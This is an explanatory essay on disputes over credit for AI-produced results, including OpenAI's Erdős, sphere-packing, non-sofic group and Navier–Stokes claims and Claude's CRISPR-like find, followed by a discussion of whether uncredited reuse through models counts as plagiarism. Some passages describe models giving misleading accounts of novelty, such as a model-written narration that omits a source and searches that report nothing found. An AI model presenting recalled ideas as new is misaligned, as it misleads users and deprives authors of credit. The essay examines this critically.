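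A long proof contains many ideas, so one result may need several of these explanations. The disputes described here are about credit, not about whether the mathematics is correct.

### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists which ones are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

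GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the ten problems. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the work, agreed that the model had only found existing solutions, but thought this was valuable because the literature is hard to search.

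GPT-5 had correctly identified earlier papers that a specialist did not know about, but people mistakenly described problems "listed as open" as "unsolved". The case could be settled without evidence from inside the model, because the papers were older than GPT-5 and it had named them.

### OpenAI's ten results and the model's narration

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next model. According to the announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices. Staff used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote versions of the proofs for the proof checker Lean. The proofs are in a paper of nearly 250 pages with the same title.

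A Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true, but it does not show which ideas in the proof are new. Henry Yuen, who had proved an earlier theorem on one of the ten problems, complains about this in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. He writes that a human paper that failed to explain its new ideas up front would normally arouse suspicion, and that the Lean proof gives no understanding.

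OpenAI also released a third document, *How the Ideas Came Together*, which a model wrote after reading the original chains of thought and the finished papers. It reconstructs which approaches failed, what changed the direction of the reasoning, and how the final argument took shape.

One chapter is about binary codes, which are sets of strings of 0s and 1s that differ from one another in enough places to survive errors. The model first guessed a formula for the maximum number of words in a code, by analogy with a known formula. For one kind of code with eight-bit words, the guess gave a maximum of 508/7, or about 73 words, but a code of that kind with 128 words already exists. The model then derived the correct formula, which gave a limit of about 262.

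False starts like this are some evidence that the model did not copy a finished formula from a paper, since a model doing so would be less likely to begin with a wrong one. But the narration is one model's account of another's reasoning, and a reader who has only the narration cannot check it against the chains of thought. It also describes the order in which the steps of an argument appeared without identifying the texts from which the model learned its methods, and the chains of thought may not identify them either.

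### Miller and the Mellin transform

Steve Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected to the first of the ten results, which is about how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed that any function with certain properties gives an upper limit on this density. OpenAI's result determines the best limit Cohn and Elkies's method can give when the number of dimensions, d, is large. That limit is about 2^(−0.6044d), compared with 2^(−0.599d) for the limit that had stood since 1978.

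In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) praises the result but says that OpenAI presented an old step as its first innovation. The step applies the Mellin transform to Cohn and Elkies's functions. Miller and Cohn had done this ten years earlier, in a paper that Miller says OpenAI does not cite.

Miller locates the step near the top of page 2. That matches the model-written narration Miller had just been discussing, which introduces the Mellin transform in the upper half of its second page. The narration cites a textbook and an online handbook of mathematical functions for this step. Its bibliography lists 90 works but not Cohn and Miller's paper.

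The main paper cites Cohn and Miller once, for a preliminary step, according to flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a blog post otherwise very critical of OpenAI. So Miller's statement that OpenAI does not cite the work seems true of the narration but not of the paper, although one citation for a preliminary step may still give too little credit.

The formulas show how much the two texts share. The Mellin transform turns a function f into a new function of a number s:

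M_f(s) = ∫ f(x) xˢ⁻¹ dx, for x from 0 to infinity

Write f̂ for the Fourier transform of f, which expresses f as a combination of waves. For functions on n-dimensional space that depend only on the distance from the center, Cohn and Miller (2016), in *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24*, give this identity:

M_f̂(s) = π^(n/2 − s) × Γ(s/2) / Γ((n − s)/2) × M_f(n − s)

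Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers. The identity means that taking the Fourier transform of f replaces s by n − s in its Mellin transform and multiplies the result by a known factor.

The narration uses d for the dimension, λ for d/2 and X_g(t) for the Mellin transform of a function g at the point λ − it, where i is the square root of −1. It gives this formula:

X_ĝ(t) = π^(it) × Γ((λ − it)/2) / Γ((λ + it)/2) × X_g(−t)

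The narration's formula is the 2016 identity in different notation. Setting n = d and s = λ − it in the 2016 identity gives n/2 − s = it and n − s = λ + it, which produces the narration's formula exactly.

But the identity predates Cohn and Miller, who call it a short calculation and refer to a textbook. Miller can claim only the idea of applying it to Cohn and Elkies's functions. The two texts also use it for different purposes. Cohn and Miller used it to study special values of the best functions, and conjectured, for example, that one Mellin transform in eight dimensions equals exactly 1/15 at s = 4.

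OpenAI's proof uses the identity to rule out candidate functions. It turns each one into a function whose positive and negative parts are equal in size, with the whole negative part inside a ball of a certain radius. The identity and some complex analysis show that if the radius is clearly smaller than √d/π, the ball can contain only a tiny share of the function. The negative part makes up half of the function, so no such function can exist. Miller does not claim credit for this argument.

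Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports Miller's view that the company's treatment of earlier work is deliberate and systematic. Whether such reuse is plagiarism is a separate question from where the idea came from. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results, meets the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. OpenAI had not answered Miller by 16 August.

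Recall and rediscovery are both plausible here. Miller is sure that the 2016 paper was in the training data, and it very likely was, since it had been freely available online for a decade. But a model that had learned the identity from a textbook could have arrived at this use of it independently. According to the narration, the model first tried an approach based on the overall size of the functions and turned to the Mellin transform when that fell short, which fits either explanation.

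The original chain of thought might partly settle whether the model drew on Cohn and Miller's work. If it mentions them or follows their notation, their work was probably a causal source. If it contains only a derivation of the identity, their work may or may not have been a source.

### The non-sofic group

In the third result, OpenAI's model constructed the first known group that is not *sofic*, answering a question that had been open for more than 25 years. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if shuffles of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes.

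The proof relies on two earlier theorems, and the Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where Gábor Kun works, explains how they fit together:

1. Some groups have a kind of rigidity called property (T). Kun showed in a 2016 paper that if a finite network imitates such a group closely, then after negligible changes it splits into pieces that are each very well connected inside. These pieces are called expanders.
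2. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom, of the Dresden University of Technology, studied what happens when there is only one expander. Any second group that commutes with the first, meaning that the order of their operations makes no difference, must then closely resemble finite groups.
3. An infinite group known as Thompson's group V does not resemble finite groups in this way. If a sofic group contained V alongside a suitable group with property (T), a single expander would therefore lead to a contradiction.

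Kun's theorem gives many expanders, but the theorem of Kun and Thom requires a single one. The model built a group with so much internal repetition that it could match the separate expanders and pick one that the second theorem applies to. The Rényi Institute describes this matching as a new method.

The proof uses Kun and Thom's theorems, and OpenAI acknowledged this. The Rényi Institute notes that the manuscript names both theorems as its main inputs for this part of the argument. The narration also credits them.

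The dispute was about the announcement, which originally said that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, told Scientific American that the 2016 and 2019 papers were exactly such progress. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity for the rest.

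OpenAI changed the sentence to say that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". According to flyingpenguin, the page kept its original date and had no note of the change.

*Scientific American* describes the proof as pasting together ideas from the literature. That seems a little ungenerous, since both theorems had been public for seven years and nobody had connected them. Thom, who has more reason than most to notice what the proof borrows, called it "creative and at the same time elementary". The reference site MathWorld now credits the answer to OpenAI and to 2026 papers by Fournier-Facio and by Kun and Thom that extended the result.

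### Thom's private conversations

Thom also asked whether OpenAI had used his own chats to train the model. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?* discusses this question.

Thom had used ChatGPT for closely related work. In *Centralizers of sofic approximations of Kazhdan groups*, Alekseev and Thom (2026) acknowledge that ChatGPT and Claude helped draft, edit and check parts of early versions of the paper. Its main theorem, like the 2019 theorem, is about operations that commute with Kazhdan groups, which are the groups with property (T).

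Fournier-Facio (2026) writes in *A torsion-free non-sofic group* that the theorem appeared online on 7 August but had been circulating for a month. It therefore existed before OpenAI's announcement, and it had been shown to colleagues and entered into chatbots. Kun and Thom quickly combined it with part of OpenAI's proof to construct non-sofic groups in a more robust way, so the unpublished work was clearly relevant to the problem.

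The published papers are enough to explain what OpenAI's proof openly borrows. Private chats could help explain only the step that matches the expanders. If Thom's chats contain nothing like that step, they cannot be its source, whether or not OpenAI trained on them. Thom could check the chats for it without the company's help.

If the chats do contain it, the answer depends on OpenAI's records, which would have to show whether Thom's account settings allowed training, whether the conversations entered a training set, and whether the model was trained on that set before it found the proof. The theorem began circulating in early July, so there was little time to train on chats about it before 1 August, although those chats may have been older.

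### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Twelve hours earlier, according to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Their result also involved a smooth outside force. They worked together privately, with a great deal of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

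Neither group invented the general approach. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing flows that break down under an outside force, though using rough rather than smooth forces. Buckmaster credits them with the ideas that made the Euler proof possible. The European Mathematical Society (2026) says OpenAI's solution also follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites.

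The order of events matters a great deal here. The dates in this table come from The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler result |
| 22 August | Lean verifies their proof |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
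| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets its agents to work |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem |
| 6 September | Lean verifies OpenAI's proof, and OpenAI staff speak with Buckmaster |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

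Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof also used an outside force. Live Science quotes his reason: "Almost nobody else I know of was working on it." He says that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, but that he does not know whether OpenAI used them and is not accusing anyone.

Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that the company denies any ties to other research. In its own, narrower statement, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. De-identifying a draft removes names and other personal details but would leave the mathematics.

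The shared use of an outside force is weaker evidence than it first appears. The official statement of the prize problem has four versions, A to D. In two, flows always stay smooth. In the other two, which allow for an outside force, flows can break down. OpenAI gave all four versions to separate groups of agents, so some agents would have considered a force without any hint from the pair's work. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, where they could have found the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

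Recall of published work could therefore explain the general strategy, and OpenAI's citations support this. It is harder to say whether the agents needed private material for the details. Their first major success was a breakdown of the Euler equations without outside force, which differs from the pair's result, and OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. But the new model began training 13 days after the pair obtained their result, so the dates do not rule out the drafts as a source.

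Human steering clearly played a part. Buckmaster says OpenAI staff first told him that the model had received only the problem statement, but the company's published account describes much more human involvement. Staff chose a set of easier problems as well as the main ones, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes after about 100 of them had solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. They gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler solution, encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and used Codex to pass the best insights between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and received this kind of guidance.

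OpenAI says these later prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. If so, its staff guided the search without supplying the main mathematical ideas. The prompts would show whether this is true, and OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of them.

The rumour also influenced OpenAI by prompting it to begin and by suggesting that the problem was within reach. So even if the agents found every step themselves, OpenAI's decision to look was not independent of the pair's work. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority for the Euler result with a force, and says it offered to do the same for Navier–Stokes when the rumour led it to believe they had solved that problem.

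Specialists could narrow the possibilities by comparing the two published proofs, looking for unusual choices that the mathematics does not force. The agents' logs should record when the strategy first appeared and which papers the agents had opened by then. OpenAI could also give the same problem and tools to a model whose training data ended before 15 August. If that model found the same route, the drafts were not necessary, but a failure would prove little because an older model is likely to be weaker.

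### Claude's elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1. Number theorists look for curves with a high *rank*, which roughly means many independent solutions in whole numbers or fractions. Elkies, whose work with Cohn also underlies the sphere-packing dispute, is a leader in this search. In 2024, he and Zev Klagsbrun announced a curve of rank at least 29, the highest known at the time.

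Claude has since found elliptic-curve examples that draw on their work. Such an example can be new even if the method used to find it is not. Anyone can check a curve from its equation and a list of solutions without knowing how it was found, so the contribution of the earlier work is easy to overlook.

This debt should be easier to trace than the one in Miller's case. Elkies starts from a family of curves built so that each has many independent solutions, then searches it for curves with even more. The equation of such a family contains many arbitrary-looking numbers. If Claude's examples belong to a published family, that is unlikely to be a coincidence, and Claude's logs should show whether it looked the family up, recalled it or got it from a person.

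### A CRISPR-like system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October, according to CNN's *Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

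Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

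If both statements are accurate, the agents could not have learned of the Copenhagen work from their training or from the biology team. The remaining explanations are human steering and independent rediscovery. Rediscovery is more plausible here than for a long proof, because the enzyme system exists in nature and its DNA was already in the databases, so two groups searching them for relatives of CRISPR may well find the same system.

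How likely this is depends on how the search began. If the agents were told only to look for unusual enzymes, their path to this one would be good evidence of rediscovery. If someone told them to examine a particular enzyme family, it would matter where that person got the suggestion. Anthropic's prompts and search logs would show the starting point, and dated records in Copenhagen would show what the team knew by then. The team could use this evidence to establish that it made the finding earlier, but that would not give it priority without publication.

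### Miller's two explanations

Miller suggests that OpenAI may have left out the citation through carelessness, or that the model may have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that the company cannot find the right works to cite. Miller would prefer to believe the second explanation, but notes that this would be an odd failing in a product that OpenAI markets as intelligent.

The evidence for carelessness is strong. In all three cases, the information was available but was missing from the text that most people read. The day before writing, Miller searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", and the 2016 paper came first, though OpenAI's own document ranked above it an hour later. The main paper apparently cites the same work, so someone or some model at OpenAI had already found it. In the non-sofic case, the announcement denied a decade of progress that the accompanying paper described.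 In the Erdős case, GPT-5 had supplied the references before the misleading post appeared.

This could have happened without bad intent, since different people and models probably wrote the paper, the narration and the announcement, and perhaps nobody compared them. Miller's stronger charge, that OpenAI deliberately disregards earlier work, would need evidence such as drafts showing that someone removed a citation.

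The second explanation is partly right. Astra could not have looked up where it learned to use the Mellin transform, because models keep no record of this. The lack of a record may also explain why the narration credits Kun and Thom but not Cohn and Miller. A proof that relies on a theorem has to state it, which naturally leads to a name, but a proof that uses the Mellin transform can be complete without mentioning anyone who used it before.

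A model that can't remember where it learned an idea may still be able to find a source by searching. GPT-5 found existing solutions to Erdős problems that Bloom had missed, and a search for earlier uses of the Mellin transform would have found the 2016 paper. Finding it would have been enough to cite it, whether or not the model learned the idea there.

Neither explanation covers private material. If a model learned an idea from Thom's chats or from the Codex drafts, even a careful literature search by OpenAI could not have revealed the source before publication. De-identified training data could not have supplied the author's name either, because OpenAI would already have removed it.

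## Whether uncredited reuse through a model is plagiarism

Steve Miller was able to object to OpenAI's sphere-packing result because he recognised a step from an earlier paper. Often nobody will notice that a model has reused someone's idea. The researcher who publishes the idea may never have heard of the person who had it first, and that person may have retired or died.

Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, describe a case of uncredited reuse through a model. A researcher types fragments of a half-formed argument into ChatGPT and gets back a clear paragraph. It seems to say what the researcher had been trying to say, so the researcher edits it lightly and puts it in an essay. The paragraph closely follows the ideas of an obscure 1975 paper by someone called Smith, in the same order. The researcher has never heard of Smith, and ChatGPT does not mention her. The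 researcher discloses the use of ChatGPT in a note at the end of the essay.

If the researcher had pasted Smith's paper into the context, or ChatGPT had found it by searching, someone could have traced the idea. Earp and colleagues would blame the researcher's haste or the tool's design. They are more interested in cases where the idea comes from the model's weights.

### A loss with nobody to blame

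Their argument runs as follows:

1. Plagiarism is wrong mainly because it sends credit to the wrong person. Someone gains credit they have not earned, and someone else loses credit they deserve. Both can happen by accident.
2. Smith's paper was in the training data and helped to shape the paragraph.
3. The essay relies on Smith's ideas without naming her, so Smith has lost credit that she deserves.
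4. The researcher did not try to deceive anyone and was not careless with notes. Nobody can cite a source they do not know exists, so this is not plagiarism in the usual sense.
5. The model is not a moral agent, so it makes no sense to blame it.

Earp and colleagues conclude that Smith has been wronged in a way that the existing idea of plagiarism doesn't cover. Under that idea, people are either guilty or innocent, but here no one is obviously guilty of wronging Smith.

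Disclosing the use of ChatGPT stops the researcher from taking credit for a paragraph that the model wrote, but neither that disclosure nor publishing every prompt would help a reader find Smith.

Uncredited reuse also harms readers. Suppose García found a subtle error in Smith's argument in 1978, and Müller repaired it in 1981. The new essay doesn't direct its readers to either of them, so they may repeat the error or spend months repairing it again. Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, similarly argue that citations place a claim within existing research and let others scrutinise it. This is probably the hardest part of the case to answer, because readers need García's objection even if the model never learned anything from Smith.

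### Influence or coincidence

It is much easier to doubt that Smith's paper helped shape the paragraph, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge. They compare the paper with two other kinds of text. The Bible appears so often in training data that a model may well reproduce it word for word. A well-known paper in a small field, which they call Jones (2005), probably contributed to an output that contains its main ideas. But an obscure paper like Smith's has only a tenuous connection to any particular output, and the model might have produced the same paragraph if Smith had never written the paper.

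Jones would therefore have been a more convincing victim, but researchers and reviewers in the field are also more likely to recognise Jones's ideas and ask for a citation. Unnoticed reuse will mostly involve papers like Smith's, where influence is hardest to show. Training-data attribution is unlikely to establish whether Smith's paper influenced the model's output, especially if later texts repeated what Smith wrote.

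The best reply is that Smith may deserve a citation even if she didn't influence anything, because, as von Hippel notes on 4gravitons, priority holds even when someone later rediscovers the idea independently. An author who learns about Smith should therefore cite her, however the idea reached the essay. But this reply doesn't support the charge of plagiarism. People who rediscover a theorem without knowing of the earlier proof have an incomplete reference list, but nobody would normally call them plagiarists.

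### Priority without provenance

Von Hippel was answering a letter in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that made a similar complaint, that language models hide where ideas come from and so deprive scholars of credit. He objects that academia has never kept track of where ideas come from, as the Yang–Mills case illustrates. He thinks it might be good to start doing so, but that nobody should present it as a return to how scholarship used to work.

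This objection is right about the history, but it weakens the Smith case less than it seems to. Smith is both the first source and a causal source, so she loses the kind of credit that academics do track. The objection applies better if the model learned Smith's argument from a 1998 textbook. The textbook's author would lose nothing that academic custom provides, because a human reader of the textbook could have cited Smith alone without anyone complaining.

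Readers and reviewers can ask for missing citations when a model wrote the text, just as they do when a person wrote it. They would probably overlook an obscure 1975 paper, but they would also overlook it if a human had rediscovered the idea. But a model can produce paragraphs with missing citations for millions of users, while the number of people who remember the literature of 1975 is not growing.

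### Mossel's stronger charge

Earp and colleagues stop short of calling the researcher a plagiarist. Mossel says it is plagiarism when a model presents someone's proof, argument or framing of a problem as its own, whatever the user intended. Mossel's term for this is *automated plagiarism*, meaning misattribution that comes from the way models generate text.

The argument starts from experiments in which Carlini and colleagues got language models to reproduce passages of their training data word for word. Mossel expects the same to happen with ideas, except that the model will often reword them. Since the training data is secret, the user can't tell whether an answer combines many sources or paraphrases one. Many users will assume the result is new and publish it as their own.

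A search can make misattribution worse. According to Mossel, models are usually careful not to claim a discovery. When a user asks whether a result is known, the model reports that it searched and found nothing. The user takes this as evidence that the result is new and announces it. Even if the model's report is accurate and the user is honest, the paper's claim of novelty is still false. Mossel calls this laundering the misattribution through the user.

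This could easily happen, because even models with a search engine often failed to recognise Gupta and Pruthi's disguised copies. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that an idea is new, though it sounds like the result of a careful check. Nobody seems to have counted how many published claims of novelty began with such a search.

Mossel's larger claim, that much of the recent literature contains automated plagiarism, goes beyond the evidence. Mossel infers that models which repeat text must also repeat ideas, and that researchers who use models to write prose must also be taking ideas from them. Both are reasonable guesses. But Mossel also argues that nobody can currently tell whether models reason or retrieve, because companies keep the training data and transcripts secret. If so, nobody can currently tell how common automated plagiarism is either.

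Classifying each output as either reasoning or retrieval is also too simple. Mossel treats an output as evidence of plagiarism if someone can point to a near-duplicate in the training data, and as evidence of reasoning if they can't. But finding a near-duplicate doesn't prove the model used it, and one output can mix borrowed and new steps, as OpenAI's proof about non-sofic groups did.

Some cases are plagiarism in the ordinary sense. Mossel imagines someone who tells an agent to read a conference's latest proceedings and combine the results into a new submission without credit. That person is plagiarising on purpose, and the agent only makes it faster.

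### Whether a program can plagiarise

Brian Martin of the University of Wollongong also uses Mossel's term. In *Automated plagiarism*, Martin (2026) compares a model to a speechwriter who copies from someone else's speech. The politician who delivers the speech takes credit for the work of the speechwriter, who took the material from a third person. People rarely object to politicians using speechwriters, although the practice fits most definitions of plagiarism. Martin calls such accepted practices institutionalised plagiarism.

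Martin does not think a model has purposes or understands what it is doing. Calling it a plagiarist is an analogy, which Martin finds useful because the output resembles that of human plagiarists. The analogy is least helpful for assigning blame. A politician can sack a speechwriter who copies, and the speechwriter will probably be more careful in the next job. With a model, any duty to prevent copying has to fall on the people who use it or the company that built it.

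Earp and colleagues partly accept this. They say that a researcher who knows the risk may bear some responsibility for using a model at all, and that developers may have a duty to improve attribution. They also suggest that researchers should check a model's paragraphs against the literature. But if researchers should check, one who doesn't has been careless, and the claim that nobody is to blame for Smith's loss holds only if the researcher checked and found nothing.

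### People forget their sources too

People also present other people's ideas as their own without knowing it. This is called *cryptomnesia*, and it happens when someone remembers an idea but forgets where it came from. Berry (2025), in *Provenance Anxiety*, a reply to Earp and colleagues, argues that all scholarship works more or less like this. Scholars build their ideas from half-remembered books, classes and conversations, and a complete list of an article's sources would be longer than the article. Berry thinks language models only make it harder to believe in the solitary author, and that the provenance problem would disappear if scholars gave up that belief.

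Berry is right that nobody can list every influence, but academic credit does not require a complete list. It has always depended on acknowledging particular sources that someone can identify. A scholar who learns that Smith published the same argument in 1975 would normally add a citation rather than reply that all writing is a patchwork.

Earp and colleagues count cryptomnesia as a form of plagiarism, because forgetting a source takes credit from its author just as hiding it does, so cryptomnesia does not make the use of a model innocent either. The closest human parallel to their case is a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago, forgot her, and now offers her idea as friendly advice. They see two differences between the cases, which are that a model does this on a far larger scale and that the colleague, unlike the model, could share the blame.

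The researcher is also in a worse position because the program was trained on much of the published literature, which is a reason to suspect that its suggestion is already in print. Someone who gets a suggestion over coffee has no particular reason to suspect that.

### What everybody knows

Much of what a model writes needs no citation. Martin gives the example of a biologist, who can discuss evolution without citing Darwin or Wallace because readers know whose idea it was. Mossel also exempts common knowledge, and Earp and colleagues accept that much of what models produce is too generic to belong to anyone.

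The rule that common knowledge needs no citation doesn't help a researcher decide whether a particular paragraph needs one. A model describes a single scholar's argument in the same confident textbook style as natural selection, and people who don't know an idea can't tell whether specialists consider it common knowledge. For example, a reference to a calculus textbook would have helped the reviewers of Mary Tai's 1994 paper, which presented the trapezoidal rule as a new method, though no mathematician would have needed it.

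### Why copyright does not help Smith

Smith could not do much about the essay in court. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but US law expressly excludes ideas, methods, concepts and discoveries themselves, however original. A paraphrase that stays very close to Smith's wording or detailed structure might infringe, but restating her argument in new words would not.

Plagiarism and copyright infringement differ in other ways too. Martin notes that a person can plagiarise a text that is no longer in copyright, or never was. Authors can also sell their copyright, and academics often sign theirs over to a publisher, so a successful lawsuit might benefit the publisher rather than Smith.

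The lawsuits Mossel lists against AI companies are mostly about copying texts to train models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic reportedly settled for $1.5 billion. Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta*, but on narrow grounds. Elsevier and other publishers sued Meta in May 2026, in what Mossel describes as the first such class action by a major scientific publisher. A win would compensate the publishers for copied papers, but it would not require anyone to cite the people whose ideas the papers contain.

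### What counts as misconduct

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, defines plagiarism as presenting other people's "data, words or theories" as one's own without proper acknowledgement. JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, quotes this definition in its policy. The definition does not require intent, so, read literally, it covers the researcher who unknowingly published Smith's argument.

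The US rule for research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), also covers ideas and does not require intent. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines plagiarism as "the appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words, without giving appropriate credit". It excludes disputes over authorship and credit, such as those between former collaborators.

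So Earp and colleagues are only partly right that existing definitions miss the Smith case. The definitions may well cover it, but a finding of misconduct requires more. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, an institution has to show three things:

- The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
- The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
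- The allegation is more likely true than not.

The last of these may be enough to defeat Smith's complaint. If "appropriation" means that the idea came from Smith, the institution would have to show that influence was more likely than coincidence, and it would rarely have the evidence to do so when the idea came from a model's weights. The institution must also consider any credible evidence of honest error.

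Some funders now define research misconduct to include plagiarism committed through tools such as AI. Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI* quotes the definition that the National Science Foundation has used since December 2025. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik recommended a similar change in a commentary described in Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026). Under such a definition, a researcher can no longer use the defense that the model did the copying, but the definition doesn't settle what the researcher knew.

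NIH (2026) does not consider grant applications that AI substantially developed, because it does not regard them as the applicants' original ideas. This policy addresses undeserved credit without requiring anyone to identify whose ideas the model used.

The philosophers Savulescu and Schuklenk would drop the concept of plagiarism altogether. *Forget Plagiarism* calls it "functionally obsolete", because anyone can have a model reword stolen text until no software detects it. They would judge academic work by its originality, its usefulness and what the human contributed. Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, adds that journals need a named person who vouches for the claims and the cited sources, and who faces consequences if they are false. This would make someone answer for an invented reference, but it would do less for Smith, because she isn't cited.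 Anyone judging the essay's originality would still have to find out whether someone like Smith had the idea first.

### When skipping the search becomes reckless

A researcher who has never heard of Smith isn't plagiarising her intentionally or knowingly, so a finding of misconduct would depend on recklessness. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Recklessly* (2024), defines this as acting "with indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Online Ethics Center's *Federal Policy on Research Misconduct* distinguishes recklessness from negligence, which is not misconduct. People are reckless if they go ahead despite knowing about a large and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have known about it but didn't.

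It is getting harder for researchers to say they didn't know that using AI can lead to plagiarism. NIH warned in July 2025 that it "may result in plagiarism" (University of Maine, *NIH Notice*, 2025). In August 2026 the US Office of Research Integrity released guidance on generative AI in misconduct cases. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research* summarises its advice that researchers should find out whether ideas they take from AI came from someone else's work, and cite the original. Disclosing the use of AI helps, but does not rule out a finding of misconduct. Each warning makes it easier to argue that a researcher who ignores the risk is reckless and not just negligent.

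*The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* (Spector-Bagdady, 2025) describes the closest precedent, a 2018 case about data. The case was against a researcher, Kreipke, who knew on joining a laboratory that it was disorganised and kept poor records. The judge found it reckless to assume that material from the laboratory was reliable enough to publish. By the same reasoning, it could be reckless to assume that a model's ideas are original while knowing that the model keeps no record of its sources.

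But the judge defined recklessness as acting "without proper caution" despite a known risk, while the rule that took effect in January 2026 requires indifference. Spector-Bagdady thinks it is too early to tell whether the new wording will matter. It might protect a researcher who made one honest but clumsy search, since someone who searched was arguably not indifferent.

How much work a search takes affects whether researchers normally do it. In 1990, looking for an unknown predecessor of one paragraph could have taken days in a library, and few people would have expected it. A model can now search for an idea under a dozen names in minutes. Once most researchers in a field do this routinely, skipping it will look like a significant departure from accepted practice and will be hard to explain except as indifference.

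Quick searches still miss things, though. According to Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, ORI cautions that plagiarism detectors may not work well on AI-generated text. It would therefore be fair to judge researchers by how they searched, not by whether the search succeeded. Someone who announces a major new result after only asking the model that produced it, knowing that such searches often fail, is close to reckless. A researcher who tried several descriptions of the idea, read the nearest papers and asked a specialist, but still missed Smith, has made an honest mistake. A minor argument in an essay that doesn't claim to be novel should need less work than either.

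The researcher can claim not to have known about Smith's paper only until somebody points it out. If the researcher then presents the argument as original in the next article, the omission is deliberate, and it no longer matters where the model got the argument.

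## What records and rules would let others check an idea's origin

In October 2025, GPT-5 found solutions to ten supposedly open Erdős problems in ten overlooked papers. Anyone who believed it had solved the problems itself had reason to think it could find proofs that had defeated specialists, which takes a different ability from searching the literature. A model that can only search is limited to problems someone has already solved, but one that can work things out for itself may answer questions nobody has answered, including dangerous ones, such as how to make a virus spread faster. People judging what a model can do, and what risks it poses, therefore need to know where its results came from.

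Mistaking a model's recall for reasoning makes it look more capable than it is, while dismissing its new work as recall leaves people unprepared for what it does next. Many results are a mixture of the two. Scientific American attributed OpenAI's proof about non-sofic groups to "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces" rather than any profound leap. That judgment depends on where the pieces came from. If the step that matches the expanders is new, "patience" seems to understate the model's ability, but if the step turned out to be in an earlier paper, the proof would be weaker evidence of that ability.

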